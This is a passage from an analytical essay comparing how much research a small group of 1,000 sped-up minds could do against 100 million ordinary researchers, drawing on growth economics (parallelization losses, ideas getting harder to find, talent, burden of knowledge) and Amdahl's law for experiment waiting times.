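(1,000,000 × 1,000^λ) / (10 × 100,000,000^λ) = 10^(5(1 − λ)).

At λ = 1, the groups tie. At λ = 0.75, the small group does about 18 times as much effective research as the large one, and at λ = 0.5, about 316 times as much. At λ = 0.75, the small group needs only about 56,000 of its million years to match what the large group does in ten. If the small group is sped up, that takes less than seven months of wall-clock time. With λ still at 0.75, the large group would have to grow to about 4.6 billion people to catch up.

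### From effort to results

Eighteen times as much research doesn't mean 18 times as much progress, because people tend to make the easy discoveries first. The economist Charles Jones added this to the law in 1995. If A is the level of technology and N the number of researchers, then

yearly gain in A = δ × N^λ × A^(1 − β),

where δ is a constant and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers raises A by the same percentage every year. If β is above 0, the percentage falls as A rises.

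Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, adds up the gains over time. For a group of fixed size working for T years, the result is

A_final^β = A_start^β + βδ × N^λ × T.

If the new research is much greater than all earlier research combined, we can ignore the starting level, and A_final is proportional to total effective research to the power 1/β. MacAskill and Moorhouse use β = 2.4, which Bloom and colleagues estimated for the whole US economy. Since 18^(1/2.4) is about 3.3, the small group reaches about 3.3 times the large group's level of technology. At the 1.25% a year that MacAskill and Moorhouse take as normal growth, the large group would be about 96 years behind.

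It is fair to ignore the starting level because the new research would far exceed all past research. In their model, the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, so effective research grows by 0.75 × 4% = 3% a year. If that has always been true, all past research adds up to 1/0.03, or about 33 years at today's rate. Mathematicians do an estimated total of just over 400 years of work per day, which implies that there are about 150,000 of them. Past research in mathematics then comes to about 250,000 units of effective research, compared with 10 million for the large group and 178 million for the small one. The large group would finish at about 4.7 times today's level and the small group at about 15 times.

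These figures are calculated as if mathematics behaved like the whole economy. Mathematics also has no agreed measure of progress, so it is unclear what "15 times today's level" would mean. But the figures illustrate how much β shrinks the difference between the groups.

### Why 1,000 people can't keep up exponential growth

With a fixed number of researchers, A grows under the law in proportion to T^(1/β) once the starting level no longer matters. At β = 2.4, A doubles when the group's total research reaches 5.3 times its current amount. The small group therefore reaches three quarters of its final level in the first 500,000 of its million years. Its technology improves by about 0.03% a year after a century and by about 0.00004% a year at the end. The large group's progress slows in the same way, but the group stops work after ten years.

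Not all economists accept this. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, a forum post on growth theory, describes rival models in which a constant population can keep technology growing exponentially. If the population grows, people develop more kinds of goods, and the research effort per good stays the same. In these models, the large group would improve a vast number of products by perhaps 1% a year for ten years, or about 10% in total. The small group would work on far fewer products for a million years, and at 1% a year those products would improve by a factor with more than 4,300 digits.

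No real technology can improve that much, and some algorithms are already close to their limits. Any method that sorts 1,000 numbers by comparing them needs at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case, because there are 1,000! possible orders and each comparison can at best halve the number that remain. Merge sort needs at most 8,977, so even a million years of research could reduce that by only about 5%. The rival models might still be right about a few decades of growth, but they can't describe the small group's whole million years unless the group keeps finding new things to improve.

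A fixed population could also escape the slowdown by building machines that do research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out when AI systems would speed up AI progress even with a fixed number of human researchers and fixed computing power. They measure AI ability with an index and estimate that, for this to happen, each extra point would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Their rough calculation is that each point has recently raised it by about 9%, though that figure has been increasing. Tadepalli uses a different model and finds that progress accelerates in 49% of his simulations.

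If either group built machines like this, the number of human researchers would matter much less. The large group would probably build them first in calendar time, because at λ = 0.75 it does about 5,600 times as much effective research per year. But if ten years weren't enough, only the small group would have time to try again.

### How much harder do ideas get?

Clancy's OECD review, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, covers the evidence on β. Most of the debate concerns a 2020 paper by Bloom and colleagues, who compared progress in several industries with the research that went into it. In nearly every case, improving a technology by the same percentage took more and more research. For instance, the number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years for decades. According to EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, Bloom and colleagues found that keeping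 this up takes 18 times as much research as it did in 1971.

Whether that counts as ideas getting harder to find depends partly on whether people expect steady percentage growth or steady absolute gains. Between 1980 and 2008, US agricultural research stayed roughly constant, and corn yields rose from about 100 to 150 bushels per acre, at a fairly steady 1.5 bushels a year. The growth rate therefore fell from 1.5% to 1%. Bloom and colleagues would say ideas got harder to find, since the same research effort produced smaller percentage gains. Their critics reply that it still added 1.5 bushels a year. In the law, a steady absolute gain from a fixed number of researchers means β is 1. If mathematics progressed this way, 18 times as much research would give 18 times as much progress.

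So β depends on what we measure. Doubling every two years for forty years multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about a million. If that takes 18 times the research, β is only about 0.2, even if nothing is lost by working in parallel. On the same assumption, Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the whole economy is 3.1. The two differ because a chip with a million times as many transistors doesn't make the economy a million times as productive.

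Critics also object that looking at one technology at a time misses the invention of new ones. A study of horse breeding, for example, would miss the invention of the car. Bloom and colleagues tried to allow for this by also studying years of life saved, which can come from any kind of medicine, and companies' sales and market value, which can come from any product. They found the same pattern. But these measures have problems too. For example, a company can grow by entering a larger market without inventing anything.

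Algorithms improve at very different rates. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, summarise an analysis of how much different classes of algorithms have improved on very large datasets over several decades. Close to half had hardly improved. About a quarter had doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter had done so in less than a year. No single β fits all these classes. A group that can choose its problems should also do better than the average, since it can avoid algorithms with little room left to improve.

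AI software has improved unusually fast. Tadepalli estimates that its efficiency has grown about 1.07 times as fast as the research effort behind it, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. If λ is 0.75, the central estimate implies a β of about 0.7, and the small group's 18-fold advantage in research becomes a 61-fold advantage in efficiency. Across the interval, the efficiency advantage ranges from about 6-fold to 16,000-fold. These figures depend on a trend of a few years continuing through a billion person-years of work, and that is very unlikely if AI software has limits like those on sorting.

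### Where the 0.75 comes from

The value λ = 0.75 is an assumption. MacAskill and Moorhouse took it from Bloom and colleagues, and they explain that it is hard to tell the losses from parallel work apart from the growing difficulty of ideas. When the number of researchers grows steadily, the law settles down to

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of the number of researchers.

With 4% growth in researchers and 1.25% growth in technology, λ/β is about 0.31. λ = 1 with β = 3.1 fits this history about as well as λ = 0.5 with β = 1.55. We therefore can't tell from these growth rates whether people repeat very little of each other's work while ideas get harder quickly, or repeat a lot of it while ideas get harder slowly.

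This uncertainty affects the comparison in two ways. If λ is lower, the small group does more effective research than the large one. The matching β is then also lower, so the extra research produces more progress.

| λ | Small group's advantage in effective research | β that fits the same history | Small group's advantage in final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 3.1 | none |
| 0.875 | 4.2 times | 2.7 | 1.7 times |
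| 0.75 | 18 times | 2.4 | 3.3 times |
| 0.5 | 316 times | 1.55 | 41 times |

If we had kept β at 2.4 in the last row, the small group's advantage in final level would be only 11 times.

Economists disagree about which row is closest to the truth. Jones and Williams found some evidence for a λ above 0.5, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse. Sequeira and Neves pooled many estimates in 2020 and found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort.

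Work by Ekerdt and Wu (2024) suggests a higher λ. The people with the most ability tend to become researchers first, so average ability falls as the profession grows. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, Ekerdt and Wu attribute about half of the apparent loss from parallel work to this decline. If so, a measured λ of 0.75 would be about 0.875 with ability held constant. The higher figure is the right one for this comparison because both groups come from the same pool of trained researchers. The small group would then do about four times as much effective research, rather than 18 times as much.

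Bloom and colleagues count researchers by dividing total research spending by a scientist's wage, which gives the number of scientists the money could hire if none of it went on equipment. In Clancy's example, an industry that spends $20 million when scientists earn $20,000 has 1,000 effective researchers, but only 500 real ones if half the money goes on equipment. An estimate of λ from such data therefore describes the effect of adding researchers along with laboratories and computers. It may be too optimistic if the added researchers have to share existing machines.

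The size of the jump is another reason for doubt. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the effective number of researchers worldwide grew about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, whereas the large group has 100,000 times as many people as the small one. Researchers also had decades to start new journals, specialities and conferences as their numbers grew. Even if λ was 0.75 over those 90 years, we can't infer from that how a sudden 100,000-fold increase would go.

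### When Soviet mathematicians came to America

To separate λ from β, economists need the number of researchers to change suddenly, for a reason unrelated to how hard the next discoveries are. This happened in mathematics after the Soviet Union collapsed, when more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, about a third of them to the United States. George Borjas and Kirk Doran studied the effects in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012).

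Soviet and American mathematicians had worked largely apart for decades and had developed different specialities. For example, differential equations were especially popular in the Soviet Union, and statistics in the United States. When Soviet mathematicians arrived, some Americans therefore suddenly had many new colleagues in their fields, while others had hardly any. Borjas and Doran compared how the two groups' publications changed after 1992.

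After the Soviet mathematicians arrived, the output of the Americans whose work overlapped most with theirs fell relative to that of other American mathematicians. These Americans were also more likely to move to lower-ranked institutions or stop publishing, and less likely to write papers that became very highly cited. The Soviet mathematicians' own papers roughly made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the total number of papers grew much.

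The study measures competition for jobs and journal pages as well as any shortage of ideas, so it doesn't show that more mathematicians produce no more mathematics. If that were true, λ would be close to 0 and the small group would have an advantage of nearly 100,000 in effective research. The number of university posts didn't rise just because more mathematicians had arrived, so a newcomer who got a job often took one that an American would have had. Journals also had limited space. In the thought experiment, everyone has ten years of paid work, so nobody has to leave. The newcomers were also few compared with the whole American profession, so even with λ = 1 we would expect only a small increase in its total output.

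Paper and citation counts may also understate what the émigrés contributed. They brought methods that many Americans had never seen, and a paper that introduces a new technique to a field may be worth several that use familiar ones. Some of the benefit may have come after the period the study covered.

MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the study as suggestive support for the idea that more researchers produce more research, but its main result suggests the opposite. Their other example supports the idea better. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger studied Jewish chemists who fled Nazi Germany for the United States, and found that American inventors' patents rose by 31% in the refugees' fields. Most of the increase came from inventors who were new to those fields. So newcomers may help a field most when it has room to grow. The large group could make room by opening new fields as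 it fills the old ones, provided there are enough worthwhile problems.

### A limit on how many people can help

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that progress in a short period is limited, however many people are added. If λ is 0.75, the law would instead allow enough people to make any amount of progress in any length of time, even ten minutes. Trammell's example is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times over. A good enough simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but someone has to build it first.

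Trammell therefore adds a second quantity to the law, which he calls parallelization technology. It covers whatever lets people divide up work, coordinate it and put the results together. At any moment it sets a limit P on how many researchers can be useful at once, and effective research depends on the smaller of N and P:

effective research per year = min(N, P)^λ.

This resembles the critical group size in the chain-of-steps model, except that Trammell's limit rises as people invent better tools.

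The limit could matter far more than the exact value of λ. If P is at least 1,000, everyone in the small group can be useful, while most of the large group may have nothing useful to do.

| Limit on useful researchers | Share of the large group that can help | Small group's advantage if λ = 1 | Small group's advantage if λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million or more | 100% | none | 18 times |
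| 1 million | 1% | 100 times | 562 times |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 times | about 18,000 times |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 100,000 times | 100,000 times |

With β = 2.4, the 562-fold advantage in the second row would give the small group about 14 times the large group's final level of technology.

These figures assume that the limit stays fixed for ten years, but the large group would have 99 million idle people who could try to raise it. If the limit began at one million and doubled every year, it would reach 100 million in under seven years. At λ = 0.75, the small group's advantage would then fall from 562 times to about 34 times. If the limit doubled only every five years, the advantage would still be about 320 times. Trammell points out that raising the limit is itself a research problem, so adding people can't speed that up without bound either.

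Mathematicians already have some technology of this kind, such as Polymath's shared database and the plans that people write for Lean proofs, but nobody designed it for millions of people. A crowd may also be unable to share the work of writing the plan.

A sudden limit is a simplification, because in practice the millionth researcher probably adds a little less than the 999,999th. In a note, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a smoother version, which they credit to Trammell. Researchers do the most divisible tasks first, and later arrivals find less and less to do. MacAskill and Moorhouse replace N^λ with a logarithm, scaled so that one more person at today's number of researchers adds as much as with λ = 0.75. Multiplying the number of researchers by ten million then speeds up progress about 13-fold, compared with about 178,000-fold under the original law.

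If we set the scale at 1,000 researchers instead, the large group works only about ten times as fast as the small one, not 5,600 times. The small group's advantage in effective research is then about 10,000 times rather than 18. The two laws look almost the same for small changes in the number of researchers, so data from ordinary growth can't easily tell them apart. (The logarithm can't be right for every group size either, because it becomes negative when the group is small enough.)

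Both versions of the law also treat researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli notes that under the usual law, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible, since some tasks are beyond beginners, however many there are. Everyone in this comparison starts with similar training, but after a few centuries a member of the small group might be able to do things that no one with ten years' experience can. In that case, the large group couldn't make up the difference with numbers, even if P had no limit.

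There is little evidence about how many researchers can work on a problem before adding more stops helping. Trammell thinks that, in the past, having too few researchers usually held back progress more than having too few ways to divide the work. If so, the historical record mostly describes groups below that limit. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time to see when extra agents stop helping.

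Another approach is to check whether each past improvement works without the others. If it does, people could have found them all at the same time. Much of Polymath's work on Zhang's bound consisted of independent improvements like these. The MathWorks contests look more serial, but a program can share most of its code with the previous leader without needing the previous leader's improvement. Settling this would require testing the winning programs' improvements separately.

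## What does a group of only 1,000 lose?

Some people are much better at research than others, and people also differ in what they know and how they approach a problem. A group of 100 million contains far more of this variation than a group of 1,000. Most of the calculations so far leave it out because they count person-years as if researchers were interchangeable.

### How good is the best person?

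Suppose research ability follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, and both groups are random samples from the same pool. If φ(x) is the height of the curve at x and Φ(x) is the share of people below x, the best of n people is on average

n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(n − 1) dx

standard deviations above the mean. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares several ways to work this out. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a short formula for groups of up to 100 million:

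(0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴.

The best of 1,000 researchers is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 million is about 5.7. If ability were height, with an average of 175 cm and a standard deviation of 7 cm, the tallest person in the small group would be about 198 cm tall and the tallest in the large group about 215 cm. On average, about 100,000 members of the large group would be taller than anyone in the small one.

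How much more the best person discovers also depends on how much ability speeds up discovery. Suppose each standard deviation of ability doubles the rate of discovery. The best person in the large group then works about 5.5 times as fast as the best in the small group, but the best in the small group has 100,000 times as long to work. For the two to discover the same amount, each standard deviation would have to multiply the rate by about 110.

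Talent matters much more if some discoveries are beyond anyone below a certain level of ability, however long they try.

| Ability needed, in standard deviations above the mean | People this able in the large group | Chance that the small group has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 135,000 | 74% |
| 4 | 3,200 | 3% |
| 5 | 29 | 0.03% |

Even here, both groups can expect the same amount of work from such people. At four standard deviations, it is about 32,000 person-years. But the large group is almost certain to get roughly that much, while the small group has a 3% chance of getting a million person-years or more and a 97% chance of getting none. (Nobody has measured research ability this far from the average, so the real numbers could be very different.)

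The small group catches up if its members die and successors replace them. If each career lasts 40 years, the group has 25 million members over time, and the best of them is about 5.5 standard deviations above the mean. But she works for only 40 years, and the group may wait hundreds of thousands of years for her.

The large group's advantage also disappears if the 1,000 are chosen as the best of a pool of 100 million. Even the weakest of them is then about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean in ability, and the best is as good as anyone in the large group. No test of research ability is accurate enough to pick out exactly those people, but a mediocre one would close most of the gap. If test scores have a correlation of 0.5 with ability, the top 1,000 scorers average only about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, but the best of them is about 5.1 above it.

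Copying the best person would raise a small group's rate of discovery more than selecting the best 1,000 people. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) forecasts an economy of brain emulations, or "ems", which are computer models of particular people's brains that can run at different speeds. Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person. In an interview with MIT IDE, he says most ems would be copies of the best few hundred humans. If the small group were 1,000 copies of the best person in 100 million, and each standard deviation still doubled the rate of discovery, each copy would work about 40 times as fast as the average member of the large group. But the copies would also share that person's blind spots, at least at first.

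### What can 1,000 people know?

Researchers have to learn what others have found before they can add to it. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the burden of knowledge. As a field grows, people can study for longer, or they can learn a smaller part of it and work with others who know the rest. *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (Jones, 2008) found signs of both in US patents from 1975 to 1999. Among inventors who first appeared in the data between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade. The average team grew from 1.73 to 2.33 people. Inventors who worked alone also became less likely to switch fields between patents.

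Jones also compared fields, measuring how much there was to know in each by counting the earlier patents behind each new patent (those it cited, those that they cited, and so on). In fields with more to know, teams were larger and inventors were more specialised, but inventors weren't noticeably older when they started. Jones's explanation is that people would avoid a field that took much longer to learn and paid no better, so those who enter a field with more to know learn a narrower part of it instead.

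The evidence on age is weaker than the evidence on teams. Jones got birth dates from a public website, which gave a unique match for about 56,000 of 224,000 inventors, and these weren't a random sample. Teams might also have grown because travel and communication became cheaper. But average team size increased in all 36 technology categories he examined, and in academic research, doctorates have also become longer and papers have more co-authors.

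If Jones is right, 1,000 people are at a disadvantage because they can't specialise as narrowly as 100 million can. Each member would have to cover what about 150 of today's roughly 150,000 mathematicians know, plus a share of computer science. But many of those 150 people know mostly the same things. If mathematics consisted of 5,000 narrow topics with 30 specialists each, each member would need to master only five topics.

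The 1,000 would have plenty of time to learn all past mathematics between them. If the profession has grown steadily by 4% a year, that work adds up to about 3.75 million person-years. If learning a result takes a tenth as long as discovering it did, the group could learn everything in 375 years by dividing it up so that no two people learn the same thing.

Remembering it all is harder. Working memory holds only a few items at once, too few for even a single speciality, so people rely on long-term memory, which is also limited. If everyone writes one paper a year, either group produces a billion papers in total. If a member of the small group reads 1,000 papers a year and remembers those from the last 50 years, she knows 50,000 papers. Even if no two members read the same ones, the whole group remembers only 5% of what it has written. In the large group, someone who reads at the same pace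 for ten years knows only 10,000 papers, but there are so many people that every paper could have 1,000 readers who remember it.

Writing preserves the other 95%, and search software can find a result for a researcher who knows what to look for. A formal library lets her use a theorem without understanding its proof. It's harder to help a researcher who doesn't suspect that a useful result exists. In a larger group, a colleague is more likely to remember it. Software may also be able to supply such results, as the AI-produced proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis suggests.

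People also don't need to learn everything their predecessors knew. Symbolic algebra replaced long geometric arguments, and students today can learn it without the older methods. If the small group regularly rewrites its mathematics in simpler terms, its members may need to learn much less than a billion papers contain.

### Can a small group forget how to do things?

If members of the small group die, each generation has to pass on its skills to the next. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks this can fail in small populations. His main example in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia at the end of the last ice age. Over about 8,000 years, Tasmanians lost skills and technologies, probably including bone tools, nets, barbed spears and boomerangs. Per Square Mile's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* (2012) quotes an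 estimate that about 4,000 people lived there in the 18th century.

In Henrich's model, everyone in the new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous one. Most of them end up worse than that person, typically by an amount α, which is larger for harder skills. But results vary by an amount that depends on β, so a few learners may do better than the person they copied. With N learners, the average skill changes in each generation by

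−α + β(ln N + 0.577).

The term with N is there because the luckiest or most inventive learner does better when there are more learners, just as the best of 100 million is better than the best of 1,000. Everyone copies her next time. A population can keep a skill only if α/β is no more than ln N + 0.577. That limit is about 7.5 for 1,000 people, 8.9 for 4,000 and 19 for 100 million. If α/β is 8, a population of 4,000 gets better at the skill and a population of 1,000 gets worse. The textbook chapter *Chapter 13 Demography* explains that the same process can improve simple skills while complex ones deteriorate.

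Critics doubt that population size explains the archaeological record. Tasmanians may have stopped making some tools because they no longer needed them, and a single island can't establish a general rule. The model also depends on people being able to recognise and copy the best person. If they learn mainly from their parents or copy whatever most people do, a larger population helps much less.

Henrich may be right about Tasmania, but most mathematics is easier to preserve than a way of making spears. People can copy a written proof exactly, and a computer can check it. A group of 1,000 is more likely to lose skills that people don't write down, such as knowing which approach to a problem is worth trying.

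A small group can also lose skills by bad luck, as *Model 9*, a tutorial on simulating cultural evolution, points out. Suppose ten of the 1,000 know a technique, and each has a 50% chance of failing to pass it on. The chance that all ten fail is 1 in 1,024. Even if every later generation has ten experts again, the group will probably lose the technique within about 700 generations, or 28,000 years. But if 20 people learn it in each generation, the chance of losing it in the whole million years is only about 2%. So the group can protect its skills with fairly little effort if it knows which ones it will need.

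The large group doesn't have this problem because ten years is too short for one generation to replace another. A small group whose members live for the whole million years doesn't have it either, except that they may forget techniques they haven't used for centuries.

### Does variety beat ability?

Some ways of thinking are rare. If one person in 10,000 would approach a problem in the right way, a random group of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including at least one such person. The large group has about 10,000 such people.

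Lu Hong and Scott Page make a well-known argument for variety in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They claim that a team picked at random from a varied population does better than a team of that population's best problem solvers. By variety they mean differences in how people represent and solve problems, not in race, gender or age, as the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* explains.

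They tested this with simulated agents looking for the highest of 2,000 points on a ring. Each agent has a list of three different step sizes from 1 to 20. An agent with the list (3, 8, 15) looks three points ahead and moves there if that point is higher. Then it tries eight points ahead, then 15, and starts the list again. It stops when none of its three steps leads higher. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible agents. A group of ten random agents did better than a group made up of the ten that did best alone.

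In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson repeated the simulation and got the same result, but she disagrees about what it means. The lists of agents she published from one run suggest a simple explanation. Several of the ten best agents have the same three step sizes in a different order, so the group has only ten different step sizes, while a sample group of ten random agents has 19. A group gets stuck only where none of its steps leads higher. If the heights are random, as on the most rugged NK landscape, that is about one point in 11 for the best agents and one in 20 for the random ones. Counting the highest point, the best agents therefore have about 180 places to get stuck and the random agents about 100.

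Thompson attributes the random group's success to randomness, which often improves algorithms, rather than to diversity. She tried groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, and they all did worse than the median of 200 random groups. But that measure only counts the positions at which two lists differ. It treats (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, even though agents with those lists can make the same steps. Thompson's test is good evidence against the measure, but having more kinds of steps may still help.

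She also points out that the best algorithm is to check all 2,000 points. A small group with plenty of time could do that, and then the variety of its members wouldn't matter. Variety matters more in search spaces too large for anyone to check completely.

Hong and Page also have a theorem, which makes these assumptions:

- Every problem solver fails from at least one starting point.
- Wherever the group is, unless it has already found the best solution, at least one solver can improve on the current candidate.
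- One solver is better on average than all the others.
- Extra copies of a solver add nothing.

Thompson thinks the theorem does little more than restate these assumptions, and she illustrates it with six kinds of solver. If we pick 50 solvers at random, with unlimited copies of each kind available, the group will almost certainly include all six kinds, and a group with all six always finds the best solution. If we instead pick 10,000 at random and keep the best 50, we will almost certainly get 50 copies of the same solver, which all get stuck in the same places. The random group wins because it contains every kind of solver, including the best one.

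Her criticism seems right. The theorem doesn't establish that a random group of people would do better than a group of the most able, because able people aren't identical and can divide up the work. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates Hong and Page's models and reaches a similar conclusion. It accepts that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but finds that the models don't provide reliable evidence of when it does.

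The theorem's assumptions fit a small group of identical copies better than a group of people. But even identical copies can work on different parts of a problem, and their experiences will gradually make them less alike. Someone who wanted both talent and variety could choose 100 very able people who think differently and make ten copies of each.

### A mind that works for a million years

Long-lived researchers may gradually lose the ability to learn new ways of thinking. Hanson thinks this would happen even to ems, whose brains don't wear out physically. He argues that complex systems become inflexible as they adapt to a particular environment, and he expects ems to be unable to compete with younger ones within a few subjective centuries. In the MIT IDE interview, he suggests that a useful career would last about one subjective century, which a sped-up member of the small group would live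 through in less than nine hours of wall-clock time.

He thinks this happens because each adaptation relies on earlier ones, which makes it hard to change one part without disturbing the others. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he compares this to old software, old firms and machine learning systems that have trouble with a new subject after training on another. Programmers can reorganise old code to slow the process, but he says they have rarely stopped it except in small, simple systems, in stable environments, or with enormous effort.

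The computer scientist Daniel Lemire disagrees. Overcoming Bias' *Why Does Software Rot?* quotes his examples of Linux and Apache, old programs that have become more flexible after years of changes. Hanson replies that they lasted because their basic design still suited the problem. In his view, people can keep adding to a system for a long time, but a different basic design usually means starting again. That would make an old mathematician very good at extending the theories she grew up with but bad at replacing their foundations.

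Studies of human ageing partly fit Hanson's account. According to the Center for Retirement Research's *Understanding the Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Age*, reaction speed and working memory begin to decline in people's 30s or 40s, while accumulated knowledge holds steady or grows into their 70s and 80s. Most people can still work productively in their 50s and 60s. But these studies can't separate decline caused by experience from decline caused by an ageing body, and only the first would affect an em. They also cover less than a century of life, so they are very weak evidence about what happens after 1,000 years.

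If minds do become inflexible, the group could train successors. If each new researcher trained for ten years and then worked for 100, training would take about 9% of their time. That's a small loss compared with the differences in the earlier calculations.

With ems, training could take almost none of the group's time. The group could train one young em for ten years and make 1,000 copies, but they would all start with the same habits and the same gaps in their knowledge. If it trained 50 different people and made 20 copies of each, training would still take only 500 person-years for every 100,000 person-years of research. Each new generation would also have a chance to start with a new approach.

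Training would get longer if there were more to learn each time, an effect called the burden of knowledge. If training grew by 0.66 years per decade, like the age at first invention in Jones's patent data, it would take up a whole 100-year career after about 1,500 years. But 1,000 people would add to knowledge much more slowly than the millions of researchers behind those patents, so the burden should also grow more slowly.

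New people may not be enough if the subject itself becomes inflexible. Hanson says he knows of no data on whether professions and disciplines age as people do. If they do, successors who learn from the same textbooks could inherit that inflexibility. The group could have a few people in each generation rebuild a subject from its basic definitions without reading the current textbooks. Most of them would probably rediscover what everyone else already knew, but the group would have a million years to keep trying.

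## Why do sped-up minds still wait for experiments?

If "fast" means sped up, each member of the small group thinks 100,000 times faster than we do, but her computers run at ordinary speed, so every wait feels 100,000 times as long to her.

| Wait on an ordinary clock | Subjective time | Most that fit end to end into ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 28 hours | 316 million |
| 1 minute | 69 days | 5.3 million |
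| 1 hour | 11 years | 88,000 |
| 1 day | 274 years | 3,652 |
| 30 days | 8,200 years | 121 |
| 1 year | 100,000 years | 10 |

The last column is a ceiling for both groups. Neither can run more than 121 thirty-day experiments in a row, however fast its members think. (On the literal reading, the small group has a million calendar years, so its ceiling is 100,000 times higher and waiting hardly matters.)

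Even quick computing tasks feel slow to a researcher who thinks 100,000 times faster than normal. A processor that does three billion simple operations a second does 30,000 in one of her subjective seconds, roughly what a large computer could do in the 1950s. If a hard disk takes ten milliseconds to find a file, she waits about 17 subjective minutes. Light takes a hundred-thousandth of a second to travel three kilometres, so two such researchers that far apart hear each other at least one subjective second late.

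### Which work waits the most?

Pure mathematicians wait the least. A mathematician mostly needs her thoughts and her notes, and a sped-up one could keep the notes in fast memory. If a computer takes a minute to check her formal proof, she waits 69 subjective days, but she can usually carry on as if the proof were right. Much of the theory of algorithms is similar. For example, a researcher can use arithmetic to work out how many comparisons merge sort needs, without running the program. Theorists still wait when they want a computer to search many small cases for a counterexample.

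Programmers wait more often, because they may compile and test a program dozens of times a day. Each attempt can take from a second to an hour. A sped-up programmer could spend 28 hours rereading her code instead of running a one-second test. She would probably catch most of her own mistakes, but not a fault in a chip or in someone else's library.

Researchers who measure how real computer systems behave sometimes have to wait for those systems. A researcher can find out how often new disks fail on their first day by watching 10,000 disks for one day, but to find out how disks wear out in their fifth year, she has to wait five years unless she can age them faster.

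The longest waits are in machine learning, where one training run can take months. Epoch AI finds that training runs for notable AI models have lengthened by 20% a year since 2010. Its *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives a faster rate of 40% a year, and projects that runs for the most advanced models could last a year by around 2029, with a 90% interval from 2026 to 2036. If each run took a year, only ten could be done one after another in ten calendar years.

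Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, sorts fields in much the same way. He expects extremely capable AI to speed up pure mathematics and software design enormously, because nearly all of the work is thinking. He expects much smaller gains in drug development and particle physics, where experiments are a large share of the work.

The length of an experiment can matter more than the speed of the mind. Suppose each round of research requires a week of thought from an ordinary researcher, then an experiment that depends on the previous one. If the experiment takes an hour, the ordinary researcher completes about 520 rounds in ten years, and a sped-up researcher completes about 87,500. If it takes 30 days, the ordinary researcher completes 98 rounds and the sped-up one 121.

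### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the gain for any mix of thinking and waiting. If a share w of ordinary research time is waiting that nobody can shorten, and everything else becomes s times as fast, then

gain = 1/(w + (1 − w)/s).

If waiting for experiments takes 1% of a researcher's time at normal speed, then thinking s = 100,000 times faster speeds up progress only about 100 times. In ten wall-clock years, each person in the small group would make about 1,000 years of progress, compared with a million if there were no waiting.

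We can combine this with λ, the exponent for losses from parallel work. The small group does 10 × gain × 1,000^λ units of effective research, and the large group does 10 × 100,000,000^λ. The two are equal when

λ = log₁₀(gain)/5.

| Share of ordinary research time spent waiting | Gain from 100,000 times the speed | Years of progress in ten wall-clock years | λ at which the groups tie |
|---|---|---|---|
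| None | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 0.001% | 50,000 | 500,000 | 0.94 |
| 0.1% | 990 | 9,900 | 0.60 |
| 1% | 100 | 1,000 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 10 | 100 | 0.20 |

The large group does more effective research if λ is above the value in the last column. With λ at 0.75, as in most of the earlier estimates, the small group does 18 times as much as the large group when there is no waiting, but with 1% waiting, the large group does 56 times as much as the small one.

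Very little waiting is enough to do this. If an ordinary researcher waits for 72 seconds of a 2,000-hour working year, or 0.001% of it, the small group loses half of its million years. The groups tie if that researcher waits about 20 minutes a year at λ = 0.75, or a little over six hours at λ = 0.5. Some mathematicians may wait less than that, but hardly any programmers do.

The small group could still make more progress if most of the large group had nothing useful to do. With 1% waiting and λ at 0.75, the small group stays ahead as long as Trammell's limit on useful researchers is below about 460,000.

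Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs a fixed amount of thought and a fixed amount of experiment. A researcher with plenty of time to think could change that mix by planning each experiment more carefully. Jones has a formula that allows for this. In the notation used here, it becomes

gain = (w + (1 − w)/s^b)^(−1/b),

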